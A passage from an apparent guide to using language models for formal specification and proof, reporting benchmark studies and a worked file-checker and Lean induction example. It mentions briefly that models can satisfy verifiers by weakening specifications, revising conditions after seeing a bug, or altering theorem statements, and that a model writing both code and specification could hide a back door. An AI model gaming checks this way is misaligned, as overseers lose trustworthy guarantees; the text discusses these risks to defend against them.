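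Across four models and four languages, this step raised the specifications' average coverage of required conditions from 71.6% to 77.6%. It also made the programs harder to verify, and the share that passed the verifier at the first attempt fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. For Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust tasks, it fell from 91% to 60%. More conditions mean more to prove, and some of the new ones may also have been needlessly complicated.

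A Java task, finding the smallest number in an array, shows how repair can make a proof succeed without changing the specification. To meet the richer specification, the model wrote a loop invariant stating that some earlier position holds the current minimum, but the verifier couldn't confirm that each iteration preserves the invariant. The repaired program stores that position in a variable that the invariant can refer to, and the proof succeeds.

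Qian and colleagues count a task as a full success if the specification covers every required condition and the code verifies against it. About 44% of attempts met this standard with an ordinary prompt. The constraint step alone raised the figure to 45.6%, repair alone to about 47%, and both together to 49.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 60% to 65.5%. The gains are modest and depend on the model. On Rust, Kimi-K2.7-Code dropped from 57% with the ordinary prompt to 43% with the full method.

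The same experiment shows why a model's success against its own specification is a poor measure. With the ordinary prompt, 91 of Kimi-K2.7-Code's 100 Rust programs verified against specifications the model wrote, and 91 verified when Qian and colleagues supplied reference specifications instead. But only 57 of the programs in the first group had a complete specification.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar separation with less success. Their method, RULER, has the model work out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then write the full specification while looking at the code. The share of correct programs that were verified fell from 18.5% to 16.5%, and the share of buggy programs with a faithful specification stayed at about 25%. A likely reason is that the model can rewrite its conditions in the second step, after it has seen the bug. Freezing the conditions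 after the first step would prevent this, but CODENOVA's results can't confirm that it would be enough, because in those tests the model wrote its own code and wasn't given code with someone else's bug.

### Fixing the vocabulary

Before the model writes anything formal, the user should also choose the existing definitions and types it will use and name them in the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, show what goes wrong otherwise. They asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and gave each model the exercise's description and a correct Python solution.

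Many of the answers didn't compile. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced valid Rocq for 78% of the exercises, GPT-5 for 67% and Claude 4.5 Opus for 60%. Yang and colleagues examined all 156 failures of these three models. In 45%, the model had mixed up types, for example by using Rocq's natural numbers where it needed integers. In 22%, it had used a suitable library function without importing the library, and in 17% it had written a recursive definition that Rocq rejected because it couldn't verify that the recursion ends. A prompt that lists the imports and the number types should prevent many errors of the first two kinds.

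The checker won't catch every bad choice of type. A specification that uses natural numbers throughout compiles even if the requirement needs integers. But in Rocq and Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Another choice is whether to define a helper concept as a function that the proof assistant can run or as a purely logical relation. A runnable definition can end up describing an algorithm, and the benchmark CLEVER bans such definitions so that models can't copy the specification into the program. Yang and colleagues think the ban is too strict for most purposes. The experts who wrote their reference specifications used recursive functions in about 40% of them, and the three strongest models used them at a similar rate. When the experts rewrote their specifications without recursive functions, the results were longer and harder to read, and Gemini 3 Pro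 Preview proved far fewer of them correct on the test cases. A reasonable compromise is to use functions for small helper concepts and to state the main property as a relation between input and output. For example, a specification for sorting can require the output to contain the same elements as the input, in non-decreasing order, without describing how to sort them.

### Requesting several candidates

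Generating several independent drafts takes little extra work and gives the reader something to compare. Where the drafts differ, the requirement is often ambiguous. Two drafts of the limit on outgoing data might well use the two readings above, and the difference would lead the user to her question about midnight.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest using several different models to write specifications. They called a specification a candidate if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that it accepts every test case and found no proof that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs. Gemini itself wrote candidates for 46 exercises, GPT-5 for 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus for 24, while three older or weaker models each wrote candidates for between two and seven. Together, the models produced candidates for 59 exercises, including seven for which only GPT-5 produced one.

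The rise from 46 to 59 depends on having a way to pick out the good draft. The benchmark's hundreds of test cases for each exercise made this possible. Without test cases, a person has to compare the drafts, and even if the drafts all agree, they may share a misreading.

### Repairing errors with the checker

Models know specification languages less well than ordinary programming languages, so many first drafts fail for trivial reasons. Worked examples help. In Le-Cong and colleagues' tests, adding notes on the syntax and two examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 8.4% to 15.5%. A prompt that split the task into steps designed by people raised it to 16.6%, the highest rate any model reached without repairing its errors. Telling the model to reason step by step in its own way had mixed effects, and GPT-4o didn't benefit.

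The next step is to return the checker's error messages to the model. Le-Cong and colleagues wrote a prompt for each common kind of error, with an explanation and an example of the repair. This raised the success rate of three leading models from about 16% to about 20%, after which further rounds added little. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to do a harder task, writing the specification, code and proof from an English description. Its 154 tasks came from an annual competition for human experts. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% at the first attempt and 9.37% after four rounds of error messages. A pass meant only that the verification tool reported no errors, so some of the passing specifications may have been too weak or wrong.

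That caveat applies to any repair loop that rewards acceptance. A model can fix a syntax error without changing what the specification means. A proof, however, may fail because the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the solver stopped without an answer, and the model can always remove the error by weakening the specification.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding up to three rounds of repair to RULER, with a model judge that could stop the process even if verification still failed. On correct programs, the success rate rose to 24.3%, compared with 18.5% for the ordinary prompt. On buggy programs, the share with a faithful specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. But for GPT-5.5, that share peaked after the first round and then declined, apparently because the model failed to identify when a specification was already right. It is safer to send syntax and type errors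 straight back to the model and have a person look at failed proofs before anyone changes a postcondition.

A specification can also compile and still be impossible to satisfy. One HumanEval exercise asks for the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiled, but it required every occurrence of the result to come at or before every string of maximum length. In the list "a", "a", the second "a" would have to come at or before the first, so no program can satisfy the specification.

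### Stating theorems and defining new terms

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics or technical prose into a formal language by a model. For a theorem, the model has to choose a type for each object, make every hypothesis explicit and put "for all" and "there exists" in the right order. Here is a Lean version of the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, with the proof left open:

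```
theorem has_prime_divisor (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n := by sorry
```

`Nat.Prime` comes from Mathlib. Suppose that the model doesn't use it and writes its own definition, by which a number is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself:

```
def IsPrimeNumber (p : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

This definition resembles the one many people learn at school, but it makes 1 a prime. The theorem now has a trivial proof, since 1 divides everything. Lean accepts the proof, and a reader who looks only at the theorem won't notice the problem.

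The two versions differ mainly in how much they have been tested. Mathlib has many theorems about `Nat.Prime`, and if the definition included 1, many of them would be false and their proofs would have failed. Lean checks that a new definition is well-formed, but no existing theorems depend on it yet. A definition also can't be false, so it has no proof of its own that could fail and reveal a mistake, and any mistake carries over into every later theorem that uses it.

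Library terms can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a statement about a fraction may hold for an unintended reason when the denominator is zero. But these conventions are documented and the same for everyone.

Theorems in alignment theory, such as those about debate, need new definitions. It helps to define as few terms as possible, build them from existing library definitions, and have a person approve each one before the model starts on a proof. The approved definitions should then stay fixed, because a model can alter them while working on the proof.

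There is little good evidence on how accurately models translate safety requirements into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal language for planning problems had the right meaning. The survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each relies on one or two narrow studies, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

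### Who should write the statement

Yang and colleagues' experts needed several person-weeks to write and cross-check specifications for 164 exercises that a programmer could solve in minutes. Fifty of these specifications passed the test used on the models' specifications, compared with 46 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 59 for the six models together. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the best models are approaching human experts' pass rate.

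The comparison is less favourable to the models than it looks. The pooled figure allows six attempts at each exercise. A carefully reviewed set of specifications passes only 30% of the time, so the test must also be measuring how easily Gemini can prove things about a specification, as well as whether it is right. Only 29 exercises had a passing specification from both sides. Gemini proved the two versions equivalent for nine of these and proved one direction for another three, which turned out to be equivalent on inspection. It proved neither direction for the remaining 17, so they may or may not be equivalent.

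Models are useful for drafting specifications because they can supply the names of library functions, produce alternative versions in minutes, and, with the right prompt, list conditions that a tired expert forgets. A human author's main advantage is that she knows what she wants, and writing it down forces her to settle details she had left vague. Human authors also make mistakes, as the errors in Verina's specifications show.

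Human control also matters when the point of the proof is to avoid trusting the model, because a model that writes both the code and the specification can leave out the condition that would have exposed a back door. Someone else has to write the top-level statement, or at least read and approve it together with every definition it uses. The model can still write the lemmas, invariants and proofs, since the checker rejects bad ones. The human's part takes little work if the statement is as short as the limit on outgoing data, where the owner only has to read two formulas and decide what should happen at midnight.

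## Testing whether a specification says what was meant

Careful people miss errors even in short specifications. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, wrote Lean specifications for 161 short programming exercises. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write, and a colleague spent another 15 minutes reviewing it. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the specifications with AI agents and found arguable errors in 80 of them. They sent all their findings to Thakur and colleagues, who accepted every one.

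One exercise asks for the area of a triangle with side a and height h. Its Lean specification should require the result to be 0 if a = 0, and 2 × result / a to equal h otherwise. A misplaced parenthesis makes both requirements apply only when a = 0, but the specification still compiles. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification accepts any answer, including 999, for a triangle with side 2 and height 3.

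### Too strict or too loose

A specification is too strict if it rejects some correct behaviour, and too loose if it accepts some wrong behaviour. Let S(x, y) mean that the specification accepts output y for input x. Let G be a set of correct input-output pairs and B a set of incorrect ones. Two scores measure the two errors:

acceptance = (number of pairs in G for which S(x, y) is true) / (number of pairs in G)

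rejection = (number of pairs in B for which S(x, y) is false) / (number of pairs in B)

The specification is too strict if acceptance is below 1 and too loose if rejection is below 1. There are usually infinitely many pairs, so testers use samples. A single wrong verdict proves the specification has an error, but a perfect score doesn't rule out errors outside the sample.

Many papers use "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they don't agree on which is which. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs and complete if it accepts all correct programs. Other writers call it sound if it accepts all correct behaviour. "Too loose" and "too strict" avoid the confusion. In *VERINA*'s terms, a specification is unsound if it is too loose and incomplete if it is too strict.

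Preconditions need a separate score. Nair and colleagues show why with a requirement to return any integer larger than a given integer x. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, they counted x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs and x and x − 1 as wrong ones.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
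| none | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| none | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the precondition never holds, so every program satisfies the specification even though the postcondition has perfect scores. Narrowing a precondition makes the whole specification looser, because the program has fewer inputs to handle, and widening it makes the specification stricter. For example, a function that removes the element at position k of an array, counting from 0, needs the precondition k < size. If the precondition is k < size − 1 instead, the program may do anything when k is the last position. If it is k < size + 1, the program also has to handle k = size, a position that doesn't exist.

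A specification that is too strict only rules out other good programs. A program that returns x + 1 meets the requirement above, so a proof that it satisfies y = x + 1 is still useful. A proof against a specification that is too loose may guarantee nothing that anyone wanted.

### Consistency and vacuity checks

A vacuity check tries out useless programs, such as one that always gives the same answer. The first specification of the file checker only required every approved path to start with "/work". A file checker that always answers "no" satisfies it, because it approves nothing, and a model can prove this in Lean in a line or two. The English requirement has the same gap, since "only files inside /work" doesn't oblige the checker to approve anything. The owner does want her program to read its files, so she writes a second version:

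for every path p: `allows(p)` is true exactly if p starts with "/work".

Published specifications have this defect too. FVAPPS, an earlier collection of Lean tasks, uses model-generated specifications. One task is to compute the smallest sum a candidate must spend to win every vote in an election. Thakur and colleagues show that a program that always returns 0 satisfies the specification, which requires only a few properties, such as a non-negative result.

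A consistency check looks for the opposite problem, a specification that no program can satisfy. The most direct method is to write one program and prove that it meets the specification. A common cause of inconsistency is writing "and" where "if ... then" belongs, which Sosso and colleagues found in 15 of CLEVER's 80 faulty specifications. For example, no program can satisfy "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element" for every list, because the statement is false for the empty list whatever the program returns. "If the list is non-empty, then the result is its largest element" avoids this. Finding at least one input that satisfies the precondition also helps.

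Both checks usually take minutes, but they only find extreme errors. Consistency can also be hard to check. One exercise in CLEVER is to compute the nth prime Fibonacci number, and mathematicians don't know whether there are infinitely many such numbers. If there are only finitely many, no program can satisfy a specification that requires an answer for every n.

### Correct and incorrect examples

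The owner can now list some paths with the answers she wants: "yes" for `/work/notes.txt`, and "no" for `/etc/passwd` and `/workshop/x`. Each path gives one correct pair and, with the answer reversed, one incorrect pair. The second version requires "yes" for `/workshop/x`, because that path also starts with "/work". It therefore accepts one of the three wrong pairs and rejects one of the three correct ones, so it is both too loose and too strict. Adding a slash repairs it:

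for every path p: `allows(p)` is true exactly if p starts with "/work/".

A few examples take minutes to write, and a computer can often check them instantly. Large test suites can take a lot of work if each example needs its own proof. Yang and colleagues used 123,981 correct examples for their 164 exercises, and their experiments needed more than 100,000 proof attempts.

A specification can fail a check without being wrong. In one of the tasks that Nair and colleagues used, a program has to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The model's specification forbids duplicates, so it rules out the output 2, 2, 5. But the testing software relied on Lean to decide automatically whether the specification rules out an output, and Lean had no procedure for this case, so the software recorded a rejection score of zero.

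The main weakness of examples is that somebody has to think of them. `/workshop/x` was on the list only because somebody did, and randomly chosen strings would almost never begin with those letters. The most useful examples lie close to the boundary between correct and incorrect, and finding them takes some knowledge of how programs fail.

### Mutated programs

Mutation testing produces wrong behaviour with less reliance on the tester's imagination. The tester makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a character from a string. The specification should reject each changed program, called a mutant. If a file checker compares paths with "/work/", one mutant drops the final slash. A proof that this mutant satisfies the second version of the specification would have exposed the defect even if nobody had thought of a folder called "workshop".

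Some changes don't affect what a program does. A specification should accept the resulting mutants, and a person may have to identify them. Yang and colleagues avoided this by running mutants of Python programs on test inputs and keeping only outputs that differed from the correct ones. They then asked a model whether the specification accepted each wrong output and, if it answered yes, had it try to prove that.

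Testing against the mutants eliminated none of the specifications that had passed the correct examples, for any of the six models. Perhaps models rarely write loose specifications for such simple exercises. But the check was also lenient, because a specification passed if the model mistakenly classified it as rejecting the wrong output.

Mutants also stay close to the original program. If the file checker has no code to handle the symbol "..", small changes to the program are unlikely to reveal that the specification ignores that symbol.

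### Lemmas that should follow

Instead of more examples, the owner can write down general facts that should follow from a correct specification. One such fact is that the file checker's answer depends on which file a path leads to, however the path is spelled. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so `/work/../etc/passwd` leads to the same file as `/etc/passwd`. A small lemma states that entering a folder and leaving it again makes no difference:

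for every folder name d and every remaining path q: `allows(/d/../q)` = `allows(/q)`.

A model can't derive this lemma from the third version because the lemma is false there. For d = work and q = etc/passwd, the specification requires "yes" on the left and "no" on the right. A failed proof attempt alone would be weak evidence that the lemma is false, since the model might have missed a valid proof. It is better to have the model attempt to prove both the lemma and its negation. Here, this one path is enough to prove the negation.

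To repair the specification, the owner defines a function `norm` that normalises a path. It splits the path at the slashes and goes through the names from left to right. It skips empty names and ".", which means "this folder", and at each ".." it removes the last name it has kept. For `/work/../etc/passwd`, the result is the list "etc", "passwd". A path is inside `/work` if its list begins with "work" and has at least one more name.

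Each lemma takes a few minutes to write and some compute to prove or refute. A lemma that restates the specification always follows from it, so useful lemmas come from what the owner knows about files. Since `norm` is a new definition, it should have its own lemmas.

### A second, independent specification

Another person or model can write a second specification from the same English requirement without seeing the first. A model then tries to prove the two equivalent and, if it fails, searches for an input on which they differ.

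Suppose that the second author requires an approved path to begin with a slash. The two specifications then disagree about `work/notes.txt`. This is a relative path, which means that the operating system looks for it in whatever folder the program is running in. But `norm` ignores the missing slash and treats it like `/work/notes.txt`. The repair for ".." introduced this mistake, since the earlier versions refused the path. The owner decides to refuse relative paths, and the specification becomes:

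```
def step (kept : List String) (name : String) : List String :=
  if name = "" ∨ name = "." then kept
  else if name = ".." then kept.dropLast
  else kept ++ [name]

def norm (p : String) : List String :=
  (p.splitOn "/").foldl step []

def OnlyInsideWork (allows : String → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ p, allows p = true ↔
    (p.startsWith "/" = true ∧
      ∃ name rest, norm p = "work" :: name :: rest)
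```

The table shows which answers each version permits.

| Version | `/work/notes.txt` | `/workshop/x` | `/work/../etc/passwd` | `work/notes.txt` | Test that exposed a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "yes" only if p starts with "/work" | either | either | either | no | vacuity check |
| 2. "yes" exactly if p starts with "/work" | yes | yes | yes | no | example |
| 3. "yes" exactly if p starts with "/work/" | yes | no | yes | no | lemma |
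| 4. "yes" exactly if `norm` puts p inside /work | yes | no | no | yes | second specification |
| 5. As 4, and p starts with "/" | yes | no | no | no | real program |

Comparing specifications is one of the more powerful tests. It exposed most of the errors that Sosso and colleagues found in CLEVER. Proving programs correct exposed only about half of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 exercises with a faulty specification or helper definition. Proof agents sometimes notice a wrong specification, but a loose one is easy to satisfy. Sosso and colleagues also report that Feng and colleagues had earlier run automatic tests on CLEVER's specifications and flagged only 18.

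Equivalence proofs cost more than the other checks. In the audit, a typical proof attempt with Claude cost $1.17, and attempts that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each. Weaker methods often fail on simple cases. For example, the automatic search that Nair and colleagues used couldn't prove that "the result equals x + y" and "the result minus x minus y equals 0" are the same condition.

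Two specifications may also differ without either being wrong. Sosso and colleagues judged that the English text of 13 CLEVER exercises had more than one defensible reading, and most of the differences between readings concerned unusual inputs. One exercise requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't say whether a month may have a single digit. A benchmark with only one reference answer will mark the other reading as a failure.

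### Translation back into English

A test that takes less work is to have a model that hasn't seen the requirement translate the formula into English, so the owner can compare the translation with what she wanted. A good translation of the file checker's first version would be "Every approved path begins with the five characters /work. The checker may refuse any path." The second sentence shows that a checker could meet the specification by always answering "no".

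The translating model should get the formula without comments and with neutral names, because a name like `OnlyInsideWork` reveals the intended meaning. Even then, the model may describe what such a formula usually means rather than what this one means. The faulty triangle specification, for example, looks so much like the correct one that a person or model reading quickly could easily miss the difference. It helps to ask for concrete cases, such as three surprising outputs that the formula accepts. The translation takes only a minute or two to read, so there is little reason to skip it, but a translation that sounds right is weak evidence that the formula means what was intended.

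### Property-based tests against the real program

If the program already exists, a property-based testing tool can generate thousands of inputs, run the program on each, and check every result against the specification. For the file checker, the generator should assemble paths from awkward pieces such as "work", "workshop", ".." and empty names. A disagreement means the program or the specification is wrong, and a person has to decide which.

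Testing works best on the whole system, including the disk. A folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. If `/work/shortcut` points to `/etc`, the final specification requires "yes" for `/work/shortcut/passwd`, and the program will then read the password file. A careful real program might follow the link and answer "no", and the test would reveal the disagreement with the specification. `OnlyInsideWork` can't account for the link, because it treats `allows` as a function of the path, and the link exists only on the disk. The owner can include the disk's contents in the specification or forbid links inside `/work`. If she forbids them, their absence becomes part of the trusted base.

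Such tests are easy to run, and most of the work is writing a good generator. But the outputs of a correct program can only show that a specification is too strict. A specification that accepts everything would pass, so the tester also needs wrong outputs, for example from mutants of the program. The tests also miss mistakes that the program and the specification share, which may occur if a model wrote the specification while looking at the code.

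### How benchmarks judge specifications

CLEVER requires the model to write a specification from an English description and then prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In 2025, four models produced specifications that compiled for 71% to 87% of the 161 exercises, but with a limit of ten minutes per exercise they proved at most three equivalent. The low number of proofs could mean that the specifications were wrong, the proofs were too hard or the references were faulty.

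Sosso and colleagues' audit separates these explanations. With better tools and up to an hour per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that compiled for all 161 exercises. Over three rounds with different prompts, it proved equivalence to the reference specification for 67 (41.6%). However, the AI agents judged that 159 exercises had received a valid specification. On the 80 exercises whose references and helper definitions had no known errors, Claude proved equivalence for 65. So most of the gap came from the benchmark, though the figure of 159 depends on the agents' own judgements, which Sosso and colleagues inspected for Claude but could not verify formally.

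CLEVER's test can also succeed for the wrong reason. If P and Q are the two specifications, the model must prove

for every program f: (P(f, x) for every x) ⇔ (Q(f, x) for every x).

If there is some input on which no program can satisfy P, and likewise for Q, then no program satisfies either specification on every input, and the equivalence holds even if P and Q disagree about everything else. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. A stricter theorem would require P(f, x) ⇔ Q(f, x) for each program and each input separately, or the benchmark could require a program that provably satisfies each specification.

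VERINA combines proof and testing on 189 tasks. First, a model tries to prove that the generated specification is neither looser nor stricter than the reference. If that fails, the evaluator inserts test cases, typically five correct and twelve incorrect per task, and Lean decides each case where it can. For the remaining cases, a tool generates values and searches for counterexamples. A proof or a counterexample is conclusive, but if a specification only passes the tests, the evaluator records that it might be right. OpenAI's o3 met both conditions on 52.3% of the tasks at its first attempt. Sosso and colleagues note that the proof step is rarely conclusive, so that figure mostly reflects the tests.

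Nair and colleagues combined the 350 tasks of both benchmarks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups. On the VERINA tasks, 85% to 96% of attempts compiled. Only 185 of the 756 attempts passed all the behavioural tests, but another 357 failed with errors in the testing software. In one set-up, 173 specifications compiled and none passed, almost entirely because of such errors. Scores for similarity to the reference were no more reliable. One specification received a perfect score because the software compared only two fragments, each giving a name and the type "list of integers".

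| Tasks and model | Compiled | Judged right | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, four models in 2025 | 71–87% | 0.6–1.9% | equivalence proof |
| CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 41.6% | equivalence proof, three rounds |
| CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | agents' judgement, three rounds |
| VERINA, GPT-5.6 Sol in its best set-up | 91.5% | 50.3% | tests, most other cases undecided |
| HumanEval in Rocq, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% | tests, each needing a proof |

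The difference between the two percentages includes failed proofs, faulty references and broken testing software, so it is not the share of wrong specifications. Compilation is clearly a poor guide to meaning, but the strongest models probably make far fewer mistakes on short exercises like these than the lower figures suggest. Specifications for real systems are longer and have less precise requirements, so the good results may not apply to them.

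### Errors that remain

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. In the CLEVER audit, seven runs ended with a proof that a new specification was equivalent to a faulty reference. Two of these were the empty equivalences described above. In three others, the model independently made the same mistake as the human author. The last two runs, one with Claude and one with Kimi K2.5, used a faulty helper definition that came with the exercise, so both sides of the comparison had the same error. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 together flagged 77 of the 81 faulty exercises. Using models from different companies helps, but if the English sentence they all read omits something, they may all fill the gap in the same way.

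The tests also cover only what somebody thought of. Suppose the file checker correctly approves `/work/a`, but before the program opens the file, another program replaces it with a link to the password file. No example, mutant or lemma about `allows` will reveal the problem, because the specification doesn't represent time. Someone with experience of file system attacks would probably ask about it, so it is worth showing them the specification before starting a long proof.

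Sometimes the requirement itself is wrong. For example, if a backup tool copies the password file into /work every night, a file checker that meets the final specification will let the program read the copy.

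## Giving the model a proof checker, library search and its own errors

Once a specification has passed its tests, somebody has to prove that the program meets it. The simplest way to use a model is to ask for a complete proof and check it, but this rarely works on hard problems. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, tried this with four general-purpose models on 100 problems from PutnamBench. Even with 20 independent attempts per problem, each model solved only about 5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 could see Lean's error messages, search the library and keep notes, it solved 54.7% of all PutnamBench problems in a single run of up to 50 attempts per problem, although it was also allowed more thinking tokens.

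### The basic loop

Requena and colleagues kept their harness as simple as they could, so that other researchers can use it as a baseline. In outline, it works like this:

```
notes = empty
repeat up to 50 times:
    read the statement, the last attempt with its errors, and the notes
    search the library, if useful
    write a new attempt
    compile it
    if Lean finds no errors or gaps, and a reviewer finds no cheating:
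        stop with a proof
    otherwise:
        update the notes
stop without a proof
```

The model can submit an incomplete proof. The prompt encourages it to write `sorry` where it is stuck, and the harness then has Lean report what remains to be proved at each `sorry`.

The reviewer is a second call to a model. It checks whether the first model has changed the theorem statement and looks for tricks that the automatic checks for `sorry` and extra axioms might miss.

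### A worked example

Ma's theorem about odd numbers is small enough to follow through the loop. The first n odd numbers are 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1, and `Finset.range n` is Mathlib's name for that set of values of i. Suppose that the model decides on induction and doesn't search the library in the first round. It writes:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
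  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [ih]
    ring
```

The case n = 0 goes through, because both sides are zero. In the other case, the model may assume the theorem for k, under the name `ih`, and has to prove it for k + 1. The tactic `rw [ih]` should replace the sum with k². Instead, Lean reports an error at that line, which in shortened form reads:

```
did not find the pattern
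  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range k, (2 * i + 1)
in the goal
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (k + 1), (2 * i + 1) = (k + 1) ^ 2
```

The sum in the goal has one more term than the sum in `ih`, so the model first has to split off the last term. It searches Mathlib for "a sum over range (n + 1) equals the sum over range n plus the last term" and finds `Finset.sum_range_succ`. In the second round it changes one line:

```
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
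```

The first rewrite turns the left side of the goal into the sum of the first k terms plus 2k + 1. The second replaces the sum with k², which leaves

k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)².

The tactic `ring` proves identities like this one, so Lean accepts the proof and the loop stops after two rounds.

Failed proofs are often worth keeping. The first attempt was right except for one line, and a model that only sampled fresh proofs would have discarded it. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) inspected 200 successful repairs by each of two models they had trained. They found that 186 of the first model's repairs and 195 of the second's built substantially on the failed attempt.

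### Error messages and open goals

To measure how much each part helped, Requena and colleagues started with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and added one part at a time. Showing the model its last attempt and the errors produced the largest gain. Notes on earlier failures produced the second largest, and search the smallest.

In *OProver* (2026), David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues give more exact figures for a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, that they trained to repair proofs. With 32 tries per problem, it solved 11.3% of PutnamBench. It solved 7.0% without the repair rounds, and 5.9% when they also removed the proofs of similar theorems that the harness normally retrieves.

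The drop from 11.3% to 7.0% overstates the value of error messages, because the full system could make several rounds of repairs in each try and so also wrote more proofs. In a fairer test, the OProver team fixed the total number of proofs and varied the split between repairs and fresh starts. When that total was medium or large, allowing up to 16 rounds of repair gave the best results on four of five benchmarks. On PutnamBench, the hardest, 8 rounds did better than 16. Repairing a proof built on a bad idea can use up all the rounds, so starting afresh more often seems to help on hard problems.

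The position of the error message can matter too. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter prover to repair its mistakes, once with each message inserted at the line where the error occurred and once with all messages at the end. They gave each version one attempt and one repair on each of 477 miniF2F problems. After one pass through the training data, the version with inserted messages solved 279 problems and the other solved 272. After two passes, the version with inserted messages solved 284, but the other solved only 246, fewer than the 277 that the model without repair training solved with two independent attempts. I would not read much into the size of the final gap, since the second version got worse with the second pass, but inserting the messages takes no extra effort.

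Some errors are much easier to repair than others. On hard miniF2F problems, Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model fixed 4.0% of the errors in which Lean failed to infer that a type had the structure a lemma needs, and 1.4% of those caused by an unknown name. It fixed only 0.07% of the errors in which `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, failed. A wrong name can be fixed with a local change, but a failed `linarith` may mean that the inequality is false or that the proof lacks an important fact.

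The error message in the worked example included the goal, but error messages often don't, so many harnesses let the model ask for the proof state, meaning the hypotheses and the remaining goal at any point in the proof. Requena and colleagues count the goals at each `sorry` as part of the feedback, so the separate effect of seeing the proof state is unknown. The pattern of errors suggests that it is useful. As their harness improved, the model made fewer elementary mistakes, and open goals rose from 27% to 36% of the failures. An open goal shows what mathematics remains to be proved, which a syntax error does not.

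### Searching the library

Mathlib is so large that a model often gets a theorem's name slightly wrong even when it can describe the theorem. Semantic search lets the model search with that description instead. The search program converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the library entries whose lists are closest. The model in the worked example could find `Finset.sum_range_succ` this way.

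With the full harness, including notes and search, Claude Opus 4.5 made 53% fewer errors involving unknown names and 26% fewer syntax errors than with error messages alone. Search may have added little to the success rate because the model could already recall much of Mathlib. The harness also allowed only one round of searches before each attempt, so the model couldn't refine its queries based on the results. More flexible search might help more.

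A model with a search tool may still not use it well. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro kept trying to import files from older versions of Mathlib, or files that had never existed, even though the prompt gave the version and the harness included a search tool. These imports accounted for 56% and 33% of their failed attempts, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models, which proved about three times as many theorems. A short list of valid imports in the prompt might have prevented many of these failures.

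### Remembering failed attempts

A model that sees only its last attempt can go back to an idea that failed three rounds earlier. To prevent this, Requena and colleagues tried either showing the model its last five attempts in full or having it keep a short notebook and revise it after every round, for example by recording that a lemma doesn't exist or that a certain induction doesn't work. The notebook worked better. With it, the model proved 7% more theorems on average, at a 20% lower total cost, and the results varied half as much between runs.

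Li and colleagues and the OProver team give their models only the latest attempt and its errors. They reason that a growing history makes every call more expensive, and that the latest attempt already contains most of the useful progress. This fits with the success of the notebook, which keeps the main lessons without the full history. A harness for a general-purpose model should probably include a notebook.

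Often the mathematics is a small part of what the model has to work out. In one example that Requena and colleagues print in full, the task is to prove that (a + b)² = a² + b² in a system of numbers where ab = −ba. On paper this takes one line, because ab and ba cancel. Much of the model's reasoning is about where the brackets fall in the sum of four terms, because Lean's rewriting commands require the two cancelling terms to be adjacent.

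### Numina-Lean-Agent and the 2025 Putnam

A general coding agent can serve as the harness for writing proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, to Lean. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, can inspect the goal at any line, run code, try several tactics at the same point, search Mathlib or the current project, and consult other models. It chooses when to use each tool.

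One of these tools is an "informal prover", which works in ordinary mathematical language. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof, and another checks it three times. If any check fails, the first copy revises the proof, for up to 20 rounds. Claude then has a detailed argument to translate into Lean.

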